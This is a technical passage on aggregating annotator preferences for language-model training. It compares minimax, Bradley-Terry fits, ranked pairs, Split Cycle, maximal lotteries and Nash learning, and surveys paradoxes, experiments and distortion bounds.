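|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C | D |
| 49 | D | A | B | C |
| 51 | B | C | A | D |
| 49 | D | B | C | A |
| 51 | C | A | B | D |
| 49 | D | C | A | B |

Among 300 annotators, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 200 to 100, so each of these three responses has a worst defeat of about 33 percentage points. D loses to all three, but only by 153 to 147, or 2 points. Minimax therefore picks D, although 153 annotators rank it last.

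This happens because minimax scores each response only by its worst defeat. The score doesn't reflect how many defeats a response has, or that the same 153 people would prefer any of the other three responses to D.

The Bradley-Terry fit puts D last, with a score only 0.04 below the others. A, B and C each have a Borda total of 1.51, and D has 1.47. The gap is small because the fit treats D as nearly average, although D is the best response for half the annotators and the worst for the other half.

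Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, uses a very similar example and thinks D should win. A village must choose between three sites for a park. Three mayoral candidates each back a different site, and a fourth, D, says the question needs more study. Of 605 voters, 302 rank D first and 303 rank D last, so D loses to each rival by one vote. D could become the Condorcet winner if one voter changed their mind, but any other candidate would need more than 100 voters to do so. Darlington finds it bizarre that one chance event, such as a flat tyre on the way to the polls, should cost D the election.

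D has a similar defence in the 300-annotator example. It would become the Condorcet winner if four annotators moved it from last to first, whereas any other response would need 51 switches. D also has 147 first places, and no other response has more than 51. This is a fair argument that D isn't an absurd choice, but a much weaker one that D is better than A, B and C, because those three suffer their large defeats only against each other. If the other 153 annotators could agree on any one of the three, they would outvote D's supporters.

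Such cases may also be rare. In 8 million simulated elections with random votes, Darlington found only two in which minimax elected a Condorcet loser. Holliday and Pacuit reply to arguments of this kind that nobody knows the true distribution of preferences and that improbable events happen. Their reply is stronger for language models, because the responses to a prompt are far from a random collection of candidates.

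### Paraphrases

Suppose A, B and C in the last example are three wordings of the same answer, and D is a different answer. Every annotator ranks D either above all three or below all three. Voting theorists call A, B and C clones because nobody ranks any other option between them.

With only one wording of the first answer in the comparison, that answer beats D by 153 to 147. With all three wordings included, minimax picks D, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two answers. The result depends on how many paraphrases the developers sampled.

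People are unlikely to prefer one paraphrase to another by two to one, but much smaller majorities would cause the same failure because the contest with D is so close. If each majority in the cycle of wordings were just 3 points, every wording would have a worst defeat larger than D's 2 points, and D would still win. The failure requires both a close contest between different answers and a cycle among versions of one answer.

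This is consistent with minimax's immunity to spoilers, which holds for any number of responses but protects a response only from rivals it beats. Among A, B and D, A beats both of the others and wins. Adding C makes A lose, but C beats A by 200 to 100, so C is not a spoiler under the definition.

Minimax does protect against padding with bad responses. Suppose everyone ranks a new response z below y. Anyone who prefers z to a third response x must also prefer y to x, so z can't beat x by more than y does. Adding z therefore leaves every existing worst defeat unchanged. The Bradley-Terry fit lacks this protection, as green's effect in the colours example shows.

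### When more judgments make the result worse

The no-show paradox occurs when people get a better result by not voting than by voting honestly. Darlington discusses an example with 19 voters and four candidates.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |

A's worst defeat is by 7 votes, B's by 3, C's by 5 and D's by 9, so minimax picks B. If three of the four voters in the last row don't vote, the worst defeats become 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 6 for D, so minimax picks A. Those three voters prefer A to B, so they get a worse result by voting.

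Paid annotators are unlikely to withhold judgments strategically, and Darlington thinks even real voters could hardly plan to do so. The paradox still matters because collecting more honest judgments can move the result away from what those judgments support. The Borda order doesn't have this problem, because anyone who prefers A to B adds more to A's total than to B's, so their vote can't turn a win for A into a win for B.

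Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks one winner has the no-show paradox when there are four or more options and at least 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a computer search to lower the number of voters to 12, and showed that 12 is the minimum for four options. For minimax, the paradox begins at seven voters, however ties are broken, and for Kemeny it begins at four. A panel of six annotators judging four responses could therefore use minimax without the paradox, given a suitable way of breaking ties.

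With only three responses, however, Moulin showed that minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties avoids the no-show paradox for any number of voters. Apart from ties, minimax's other failures also need at least four responses. If one of three responses loses to both of the others, whichever of those two beats the other is the Condorcet winner. The same reasoning covers a pair of clones and one other response.

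Holliday and Pacuit don't regard the general no-show paradox as a serious defect. They worry about a more extreme version, in which adding voters makes those voters' first choice lose or their last choice win. This never happens under minimax. In the example above, the three voters ranked A second and B third, so they gave A less than full support and B less than full opposition.

### What the repairs cost

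Ranked pairs and Split Cycle both reject D in the 300-annotator example. Ranked pairs accepts two of the three majorities in the cycle, skips the third, and then accepts all three majorities against D. The majorities in the cycle are equal, so the tie-breaking method decides whether A, B or C wins. Split Cycle discards all three majorities in the cycle because they tie for smallest, but keeps those against D because they belong to no cycle, so A, B and C tie.

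The comparison below draws on Holliday and Pacuit's work and on *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025). The minimax entry in the fifth row follows from the argument about z above.

| With four or more responses | Minimax | Ranked pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks a Condorcet loser | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding clones doesn't change which answer wins | No | Yes, with care over ties | Yes |
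| A winner still wins after more annotators rank it first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Immune to spoilers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffected by a response that everyone ranks below another | Yes | No | No |
| Picks one winner whenever all margins differ | Yes | Yes | No |

Ranked pairs avoids the Condorcet-loser and clone failures but lacks some of minimax's attractive properties. Adding annotators who rank a response first can make that response lose, and so can adding a rival that it beats. When there are ties, finding every response that could win under some way of breaking them can take a great deal of computation.

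Split Cycle keeps those properties, but it often leaves several winners. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) proves that it is the only rule that meets a particular set of axioms for any number of options. One axiom requires that a majority count if it belongs to no cycle, which is why D can't win under Split Cycle.

Holliday and Pacuit argue that Split Cycle's extra winners are usually worth having. They simulated elections with six or seven candidates and looked at those in which ranked pairs eliminated someone Split Cycle would have kept. In about 85% of these elections, ranked pairs eliminated a candidate who would have won if some rival had not run, even though a majority preferred that candidate to the rival. They think a rule should avoid such eliminations, which accounted for most of ranked pairs' extra decisiveness.

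A simpler repair is to remove D first. The developers could find the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it, here A, B and C, and run minimax within that group. But Holliday and Pacuit point out that the combined rule violates positive involvement with as few as four options.

A theorem that Holliday published in 2024 explains why each repair sacrifices some desirable property. With four or more options, no rule can do all of the following: always pick a Condorcet winner, never pick a Condorcet loser, satisfy positive involvement, depend only on the order of the margins by size, and pick a single winner whenever the margins all differ. Minimax can pick a Condorcet loser, ranked pairs violates positive involvement, and Split Cycle doesn't always pick a single winner, even when the margins all differ. Kemeny also violates positive involvement, and it depends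 on more than the order of the margins.

For RLHF, the clone failure is probably the most serious of these faults, because language models often produce paraphrases. Merging near-duplicates before the vote would reduce the risk under minimax, but someone would have to decide which responses count as the same answer. Split Cycle doesn't require that decision and never picks a Condorcet loser, but a developer who applied it to the 300 annotators' votes would still have to choose between A, B and C.

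## The case for a lottery over responses

A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so developers don't have to pick one winner. In the 300-annotator example, where Split Cycle leaves A, B and C tied, they could train the model to give each response a third of the time. Supporters argue that no single response in a cycle deserves to win, because a majority prefers another response to whichever one is chosen. But developers can choose a mixture that no other response or mixture beats on average.

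### The maximal lottery

The argument for a lottery uses a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. A player's payoff is the margin of their response over the opponent's, so one player gains what the other loses. In a cycle, a player who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who notices. A player can prevent this by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

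A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. If p(x) is the probability of response x, and m(x, y) is the margin of x over y, the condition is

sum over x of p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0, for every response y.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. If one response beats all the others, it is called a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, so the lottery is random only when there is no such response.

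In the running example, A beats B by 60 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 10. The lottery has to include all three responses and tie with each of them.

- Against A, C wins by 10 and B loses by 60, so 10 p(C) = 60 p(B).
- Against B, A wins by 60 and C loses by 4, so 60 p(A) = 4 p(C).
- Against C, B wins by 4 and A loses by 10, so 4 p(B) = 10 p(A).

C therefore gets six times the probability of B, and B gets 2.5 times the probability of A. Because the probabilities add up to 1, C gets 60/74, B gets 10/74 and A gets 4/74, or about 81%, 14% and 5%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

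### Why B gets more than A

B has the lowest Borda score, and 80 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B, yet the lottery picks B more often than A. This is because the lottery mostly picks C. Since B beats C, the lottery must include some A to keep B from beating it, but a small share is enough because A beats B by 60 points. A loses to C by 10 points, and B beats C by only 4, so offsetting A's loss takes a larger share of B than of A. If B's whole share went to A instead, the lottery would lose to C by about 2 points.

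This is a strange reason to give one user in seven a response that most people like less than A. On average, the lottery gives 33.5 of the 100 annotators their favourite response and 33.5 their least favourite. Always choosing A would give 45 their favourite and 20 their least favourite. The lottery's two figures match because it ties with every response, which puts its average position in the middle. By average support, it does no better than picking one of the three responses with equal probability.

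The lottery doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size either. A is the favourite of 45 annotators but gets 5% of the probability. In the colours example, the two people in five who like red best never get it, because blue is the Condorcet winner.

The lottery does protect against being beaten. Halpern and colleagues also report that Nash learning, which aims at this lottery, has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit, though that doesn't make it the best choice for these hundred annotators.

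### What randomness makes possible

The lottery handles paraphrases better than minimax does. If A, B and C in the 300-annotator example are wordings of one answer, the lottery gives each of them a third of the probability and gives none to D, the minimax winner. If only one of those wordings were included, it would get all the probability, so that answer gets 100% in total either way.

Maximal lotteries also avoid the no-show paradox, in which people can get a result they prefer by not voting. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this, and a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt about Arrow's conditions. If the group ranks lotteries instead of single options, and people compare lotteries in a certain regular way, exactly one method satisfies versions of those conditions, and it ranks the maximal lottery first.

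Maximal lotteries are also consistent between groups. If the same lottery is maximal for two sets of annotators, it is maximal for the combined set. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this matters when developers reuse and merge preference datasets.

### Two rules called minimax

Swamy and colleagues call the lottery the "Minimax Winner", citing Simpson and Kramer, and also Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn, who both worked on lotteries. But Simpson and Kramer's minimax rule picks a single response. In research on language models, "Minimax Winner" usually means the lottery.

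Both rules pick the choice that does best against its strongest opponent. Simpson and Kramer's version must pick a single response, and in the running example it picks C, which loses to B by 4 points. A rule that can pick a lottery can guarantee at least a tie, which raises the minimum support against any rival from 48% to 50%.

The gain is small here, and the two rules mostly agree because the lottery gives C 81%. But they can disagree almost completely. If four of the annotators who rank C over A over B move A to the top, C's lead over A shrinks to 2 points. A then has the smallest worst defeat and wins under the Simpson-Kramer rule, but the lottery gives A only 6% and C 91%. Results about one rule called "minimax" therefore don't apply to the other.

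### Nash learning and self-play

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to train a language model toward the lottery. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first to the second. They then train the language model so that its responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model. A margin is twice this probability minus 1, so the game has the same equilibrium as before. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the result is the maximal lottery, even if some people are indifferent between two responses, as long as those people choose at random.

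There are too many possible responses to write an equation for each one, so training has to approach the equilibrium in small steps. In Swamy and colleagues' self-play method, the model generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, the reward for a given response changes as the model changes.

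In the running example, a model that starts with equal probabilities first moves toward A, which has the best win rate against an even mix. Once A is common, C does better because it beats A. Once C is common, B has the highest win rate, and once B is common, A does again. The model's probabilities can keep circling the lottery without settling on it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the versions of the model during training approaches the lottery. They also show that one model is enough, because two players that started out the same would always make the same updates.

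Averaging many versions of a large language model is awkward, so Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, a method in which the final version of the model converges. The model plays against a blend of itself and the starting model, which damps the circling. The proof covers an idealised case in which training can set the probability of each response separately.

### What the penalty changes

As in ordinary RLHF, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the formula that the equilibrium then satisfies. In the notation used earlier, where a larger β means a weaker penalty, each response's probability is proportional to

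starting probability × exp(β × win rate against the equilibrium model).

Reward training has the same form, with the Bradley-Terry score in place of the win rate. The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the running example, starting from equal probabilities.

| β | Reward training: A / B / C | Nash learning: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% / 22% / 33% | 36% / 30% / 34% |
| 10 | 95% / 0% / 5% | 43% / 12% / 46% |
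| 100 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 12% / 8% / 80% |
| No penalty | 100% / 0% / 0% | 5% / 14% / 81% |

The same β keeps a Nash-trained model closer to its starting point than a reward-trained one, because win rates vary less than Bradley-Terry scores. The penalties in each row therefore aren't exactly equal in strength. Still, in the table, reward training also produces random responses when the penalty is strong, and Nash learning produces A more often than B until the penalty is very weak. A developer who uses Nash learning with a normal penalty will get a compromise between the maximal lottery and whatever the starting model tended to say.

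Early in training, the two methods are closer still. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* analyses a standard step-by-step version of Nash learning with a penalty. The first step of this version is nearly the same as reward training in which each response's reward is its average preference against the starting model, a kind of Borda score. The method accounts for cycles only from the second step. If preferences are almost consistent with a single set of scores, the two methods also produce nearly the same final model.

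### Experiments with known cycles

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population and trained one copy with a Bradley-Terry reward and another with self-play. For the population of five described earlier, in which blue is the Condorcet winner but red has the highest Borda score, the copy trained with the reward answered red nearly every time and the copy trained with self-play answered blue. When green was not an option, both methods produced blue.

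They then used a balanced cycle, with one person holding each of the three rankings. Self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while reward training produced green every time. This fits Maura-Rivero and colleagues' prediction about tied scores.

The two copies differed in other ways. Self-play ran for 30 epochs instead of 4, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. It had a bonus for varied output, and a tenth of each batch was a uniform sample of the three colours. It used the preference shares directly from the data, whereas the reward model's scores were learned. The variety bonus and the uniform samples push toward equal probabilities, which was the right answer in the balanced cycle. They can't explain why self-play gave blue nearly every time in the first test, so that result is the stronger evidence.

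In a fairer test of cycles, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups with consistent preferences in varying proportions, so the correct lottery was usually uneven. Self-play came very close to the correct probabilities each time, while the reward-trained policy typically ended up choosing a single option. The two methods differed only in how they estimated rewards, and the reward model kept receiving new comparisons during training.

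Swamy and colleagues' other tests used simulated robots, and some had no cycles. When the simulated judge always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward, self-play learned at least as well as reward training. When they flipped some of the judge's choices at random, self-play did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They suggest that fitting a reward model helps by averaging out the noise. So self-play can have advantages even without cycles, but it can lose them when labels are noisy.

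### Experiments with language models

These tests show that the methods can find a lottery when a cycle exists. It is harder to tell whether this makes a language model better on ordinary prompts. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, their Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons with the reward-trained one.

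Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) made a more recent comparison in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a preference model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, for 1,000 steps with each method. They used RLOO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, as the example of reward training. In Stackelberg learning, their own method, the model gives a response and then revises it. The figures are the preference model's average scores for the method on the left.

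| | Against the starting model | Against reward training | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training (RLOO) | 59% | – | 39% |
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – |
| Stackelberg, first response | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Stackelberg, revised response | 80% | 66% | 59% |

A 61% win rate over reward training is a substantial gain, but crediting it to cycles would be a mistake. The figure averages over all prompts without separating those where preferences form a cycle. The judge was the same kind of preference model that Nash-MD trains against, which favours Nash-MD. Nash-MD also had an extra setting to tune, with five possible values, so Pásztor and colleagues could choose the best of up to 45 combinations for it but only nine for RLOO.

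*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers added deliberate exploration to Nash learning and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their version consistently beat the reward-based and Nash-based methods they compared it with, using the same amount of compute. Since the other Nash methods also aim at an equilibrium, the gain over them must come from better training, not from the ability to handle cycles.

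None of these language model experiments isolates the effect of cycles. A convincing test would give both methods the same data, judge and tuning budget, and check whether Nash learning's advantage is concentrated on prompts with cycles. If the advantage were equally large on other prompts, developers would still have a reason to use Nash learning, but that reason would not be Condorcet's paradox.

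### Random answers to users

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that people who ask the same question can get different answers. In the running example, about a third of all pairs of users would. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. A user who asks twice about the dose of a medicine shouldn't get two different answers just because annotators' preferences formed a cycle.

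Swamy and colleagues reply that a lottery never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. This is more persuasive for matters of taste, such as the tone of a poem, where each person uses the model many times and the luck evens out. It is also true only in a limited sense, because a lottery leaves a minority consistently unhappy whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Developers already accept some randomness, because language models normally sample their responses, but they can turn sampling off when they need a repeatable answer, which would defeat the purpose of a lottery.

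### Small changes in the vote

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than reward training to who the annotators are. In their example, three types of people form an almost balanced cycle. Reward training leads to one response every time if the first type's share is slightly below a third, and to a different one every time if it is slightly above. The equilibrium keeps the probability of each response close to a third in both cases.

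That is true near a balanced cycle, but the lottery can also jump suddenly. In the running example, after four annotators moved A above C, the lottery gave C a probability of 91%. If two more do the same, A beats C by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so A's probability jumps from 6% to 100%. The penalty reduces these jumps. At β = 10 with equal starting probabilities, the same two changes move A only from about 50% to 54%.

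Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show that differences between groups of people can cause the same problem. They study leaderboards, where the lottery is over language models rather than responses. In one of their examples with three models, English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, and every margin within each group is 60 points. When 49% of the people are English speakers, the lottery selects models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each, but at 51% it selects model 1 with certainty.

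Khalaf and colleagues also found large differences between groups in real data. They took votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average.

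The proposed remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes of groups. On LMArena, the fully robust version spread its weight over four models. It raised the win rate for the worst-off groups on votes held back for testing, and modestly lowered it for the best-off ones. The gap between results on the training votes and the held-back votes fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.

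To apply this to responses, developers would need to know which group each annotator belongs to and have enough labels from each group, which is hard with one label per pair. Horwitz and colleagues make a related criticism of Nash learning itself, that optimising an average win rate can hide failures for particular annotators or prompts. They replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results with no significant loss in overall win rate.

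### Near-duplicates

The lottery's protection against clones is exact only if the clones do equally well against every other response. Real paraphrases differ slightly, so each extra wording gives an answer another chance to win a close contest. Suppose an answer loses to a rival by 49.5% to 50.5%. If the developers sample ten wordings of it, one may beat the rival by a fraction of a point. If that wording also at least ties with the other nine, it gets all the probability.

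Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding a variant that does no better than the original against any opponent leaves the lottery's probabilities for the other options unchanged. The result covers an older or slightly worse copy, but not a paraphrase that does better in one comparison and worse in another.

A better reply is that Nash learning doesn't depend on a short list of candidates. The game covers every response the model could give, so developers can't add a clone just by sampling one more response. With a penalty, an answer's starting share is the combined probability of all its wordings, however many there are, and a small advantage for one wording has only a small effect.

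### Unstable training

Training toward an equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward, because the target moves with the model. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot moved around a circle on which every position lost to the positions just ahead of it. The ideal lottery would spread the robot evenly around the circle. Instead, over the course of training, the robot moved steadily around the whole circle, so a developer who stopped at one point in training could have been left with a robot that favoured one part of it.

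Nash-MD's convergence proof addresses this problem, but training also has to find the relevant responses. Nan and colleagues prove that a standard method that compares only responses sampled from its successive versions can miss a rare response that would expose its weakness. In their worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, and at β = 100 the method would very probably still be far from equilibrium after 100 million samples. Typical prompts may be much easier, but the result shows that a convergence proof for a known game gives little information about learning the game from samples. Reward training can also miss rare good responses, so this is an argument for exploration in both methods.

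### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues avoid random answers by letting the players move in turn. The leader gives a response, and the follower tries to give a better one. Because the follower sees the leader's response first, the leader gains nothing from randomising. Without a penalty, the leader's best choice is the response with the most support against its strongest rival. This is the Simpson-Kramer winner, although Pásztor and colleagues don't use that name.

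In the running example, the leader picks C. The follower answers C with B, B with A, and A with C, so a user who keeps asking for something better will see all three responses in three tries. In a balanced cycle, a user finds their favourite within two tries 67% of the time and within three tries 100% of the time, compared with 56% and 70% for independent draws from the lottery. But a lottery that never repeated a rejected response would do just as well here, so the improvement comes from keeping track of what the user has already seen.

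The revised response isn't always a good default. In the running example, the revised response is B, which 52 annotators prefer to C, but 80 annotators prefer A to B. The follower's high win rates in the Qwen experiment also come partly from generating a second response, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with their method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 9%, the leader 35% and the follower 45%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the starting model scored 67%, the leader 72% and the follower 62%. Based on these results, the leader's single response is the safer default, and revision should be reserved for users who ask for it.

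## What the aggregate should serve: majorities, average benefit or distinct groups

Minimax, the Bradley-Terry fit and the maximal lottery disagree partly because they serve different aims. Minimax follows majorities, while the Bradley-Terry fit favours responses with broad support. Many developers would instead say they want to benefit people as much as possible on average. None of these rules can maximise average benefit directly, because a vote records which response someone prefers but not how strongly.

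Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1. Two very different populations could produce this vote.

| Population | Response | Benefit to the 60 who prefer A | Benefit to the 40 who prefer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cares little | A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| | B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Majority cares a lot | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
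| | B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

B is better on average when the majority cares little, and A is better when the majority cares a lot. Minimax, the Bradley-Terry fit and the lottery all pick A in both cases. The rankings in the running example also don't determine which response is best on average. If the 20 annotators who rank B first get a benefit of 1 from it, and nobody gets more than 0.1 from A or C, B is the best response on average, even though it has the lowest Borda score.

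Supporters of majority rule can reply that ignoring intensity is a strength. Counting everyone equally avoids deciding whether one person's 0.9 means as much as another's, and when there are only two responses, nobody gains by exaggerating. But real choices contain some evidence of intensity, because people are less consistent when they care less. Someone who slightly prefers A might pick B 40% of the time, while someone who strongly prefers A would hardly ever pick B.

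### How much benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to work out how much average benefit a method can lose by learning from comparisons alone. They assume that each person chooses x over y with probability

σ(η × (benefit of x − benefit of y)).

The number η is the same for everyone and measures how strongly choices depend on benefit. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is log 99, or about 4.6. The formula applies a Bradley-Terry model to each person rather than to the whole population, so people can disagree and majorities can form cycles.

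A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, with enough comparisons, the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average.

If each person makes only one comparison, some loss of average benefit is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example. With η = 4.6, suppose that 18.7% of people get a benefit of 1 from response X and nothing from any other response, while the other 81.3% get nothing from X and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority chooses X 99% of the time and everyone else chooses it 39% of the time, so X wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The votes therefore don't distinguish X from the other responses, even though its average benefit is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

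This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the benefit gap grows. A gap of 0.1 moves the chance of choosing a response 11 points away from 50%, but a gap ten times as large moves it only 49 points. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should. Halpern and colleagues note that vote shares could reliably identify the best response only if the relationship between the benefit gap and the chance of choosing a response were a straight line.

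As the majority's benefit shrinks further, the ratio between X and the others approaches

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)).

Gölz and colleagues show that if one option gets at least half the votes against another, the other's average benefit can exceed its own by at most a factor that depends on η. This factor is 2.34 when η = 4.6, and close to η/2 when η is large. A Nash-trained model gets at least half the votes against every rival, including the response with the highest average benefit, so its distortion (the ratio of that highest average benefit to its own) is at most this factor. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a lower distortion.

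The Bradley-Terry fit has a weaker guarantee because the response with the most average support may lose a direct vote against the best one. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the fit's distortion is at least about η when η is large and at most the square of the Nash figure. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since proved an upper limit of twice the Nash figure, so the worst case grows like η rather than η². They prove the same upper limit for the Copeland rule and a nearly matching lower limit.

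Neither paper gives a bound for minimax, but parts of their proofs apply to it. Minimax picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. That winner gets at least half the votes against the best response, so in this case minimax has the same guarantee as Nash learning. In a three-way cycle, every other response either beats the best one or beats the response that does. Alipour and Goyal's proof for Copeland uses only this fact, so with three responses minimax has the same upper limit as Copeland. With four or more, minimax can pick a response that loses every comparison, so the proof no longer works.

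Alipour and Goyal also construct a nearly balanced three-way cycle in which the best response is about 5η/8 times as good as the worst. They use it to show that any rule that picks one winner from rounded margins can pick a response that much worse than the best. A slight change in the mix of voters makes the worst response's defeat the smallest of the three, so minimax picks that response even with exact margins.

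| Method | Distortion for large η | Upper limit when η = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about η/2 | 2.3 |
| Bradley-Terry fit, no penalty | about η | 4.7 |
| Copeland | about η | 4.7 |
| Minimax, three responses | between about 5η/8 and η | 4.7 |

With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best model that stays equally close. The Bradley-Terry fit can do much worse. In Gölz and colleagues' example, annotators compare two responses, a and b, almost entirely with a third, c, which the starting model hardly ever produces. A tiny minority loves b, and nearly everyone gets a modest benefit from a. Because of the minority's votes, b does slightly better against c than a does, so b gets a higher score. The penalty stops the model from switching to c, so it switches to b. In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with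 η.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply that the loss is moderate unless the compared responses differ greatly from those the starting model produces. If developers sample both responses from the starting model and cap extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to η.

### What a worst case leaves out

A distortion bound describes the worst possible population, which may be very different from real annotators. The worst cases also involve small losses. In the example with X, the loss is only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratio reaches its limit only as the average benefit of every response falls to zero. Alipour and Goyal consider this a weakness of the measure because people choose by differences in benefit, while distortion is a ratio.

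The bounds also get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistency is the only evidence of how strong their preferences are. In the older theory, where people always choose what benefits them more, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have unlimited distortion. The best rule that picks a single winner is then plurality, which counts only first choices and has little support among voting theorists. The newer model avoids that conclusion by treating inconsistency as a sign of indifference, but an annotator who clicks carelessly looks the same as one who is indifferent.

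Losses on real preferences can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as measures of benefit and simulated choices that always followed the ratings. The theory guarantees nothing in this case. Yet even in the worst-off of six groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, the best fixed lottery was on average only 1.28 times as good as the one from Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random did better by this measure, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised the average benefit for the whole population but left some groups worse off. Brodkey and colleagues did not test the Bradley-Terry fit.

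*Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews several results that favour Borda for typical populations. If people's benefits are independent and spread evenly over a range, Borda comes close to maximising average benefit in large electorates. In simulations where voters prefer nearby candidates, it usually delivers much more average benefit than other rules. Darlington's simulations were also spatial but favoured minimax over Borda, so the result depends on the details of the simulation. For a developer who cares about average benefit, worst-case results favour Nash learning, while much of the evidence on typical cases favours the Bradley-Terry fit.

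Average benefit may not be the right aim either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Multiplying people's benefits instead of adding them is one way to favour the equal outcome, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

### Cycles as a sign of different criteria

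Every method so far produces one response or one lottery for everybody, and a cycle is a reason to question that. Annotators who are each consistent may still produce a cycle because they apply different criteria, such as accuracy, brevity and warmth. Choosing a single winner then discards the fact that people want different things, which may be the most useful information in the data. In the running example, a developer who knew each annotator's ranking could give all 100 their favourite response.

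Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as their income or the standard they apply. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that a response may be divisive, whereas an ordinary reward model might give it the same middling score as a response that everyone finds tolerable. Developers can't tell from the distribution who is on each side.

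Another approach, described by Halpern and colleagues, is to keep a small set of rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, proposes fitting the set so that, for every pair of responses, the share of rewards, by weight, that favour one matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, rewards with 80% of the total weight should score A higher. Each reward is transitive, but together they can reproduce a cycle in the majority preferences. The method works without information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

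In the running example, four rewards weighted 32, 13, 20 and 35 would match the pairwise table exactly. But the other population described earlier, in which C has the most first places, produces the same table from different rankings. Training one model per reward and sampling from the models by weight would produce C 35% of the time for one set of rewards and 48% for the other. A calibrated set preserves the amount of disagreement on each pair, but its members needn't correspond to real groups of people.

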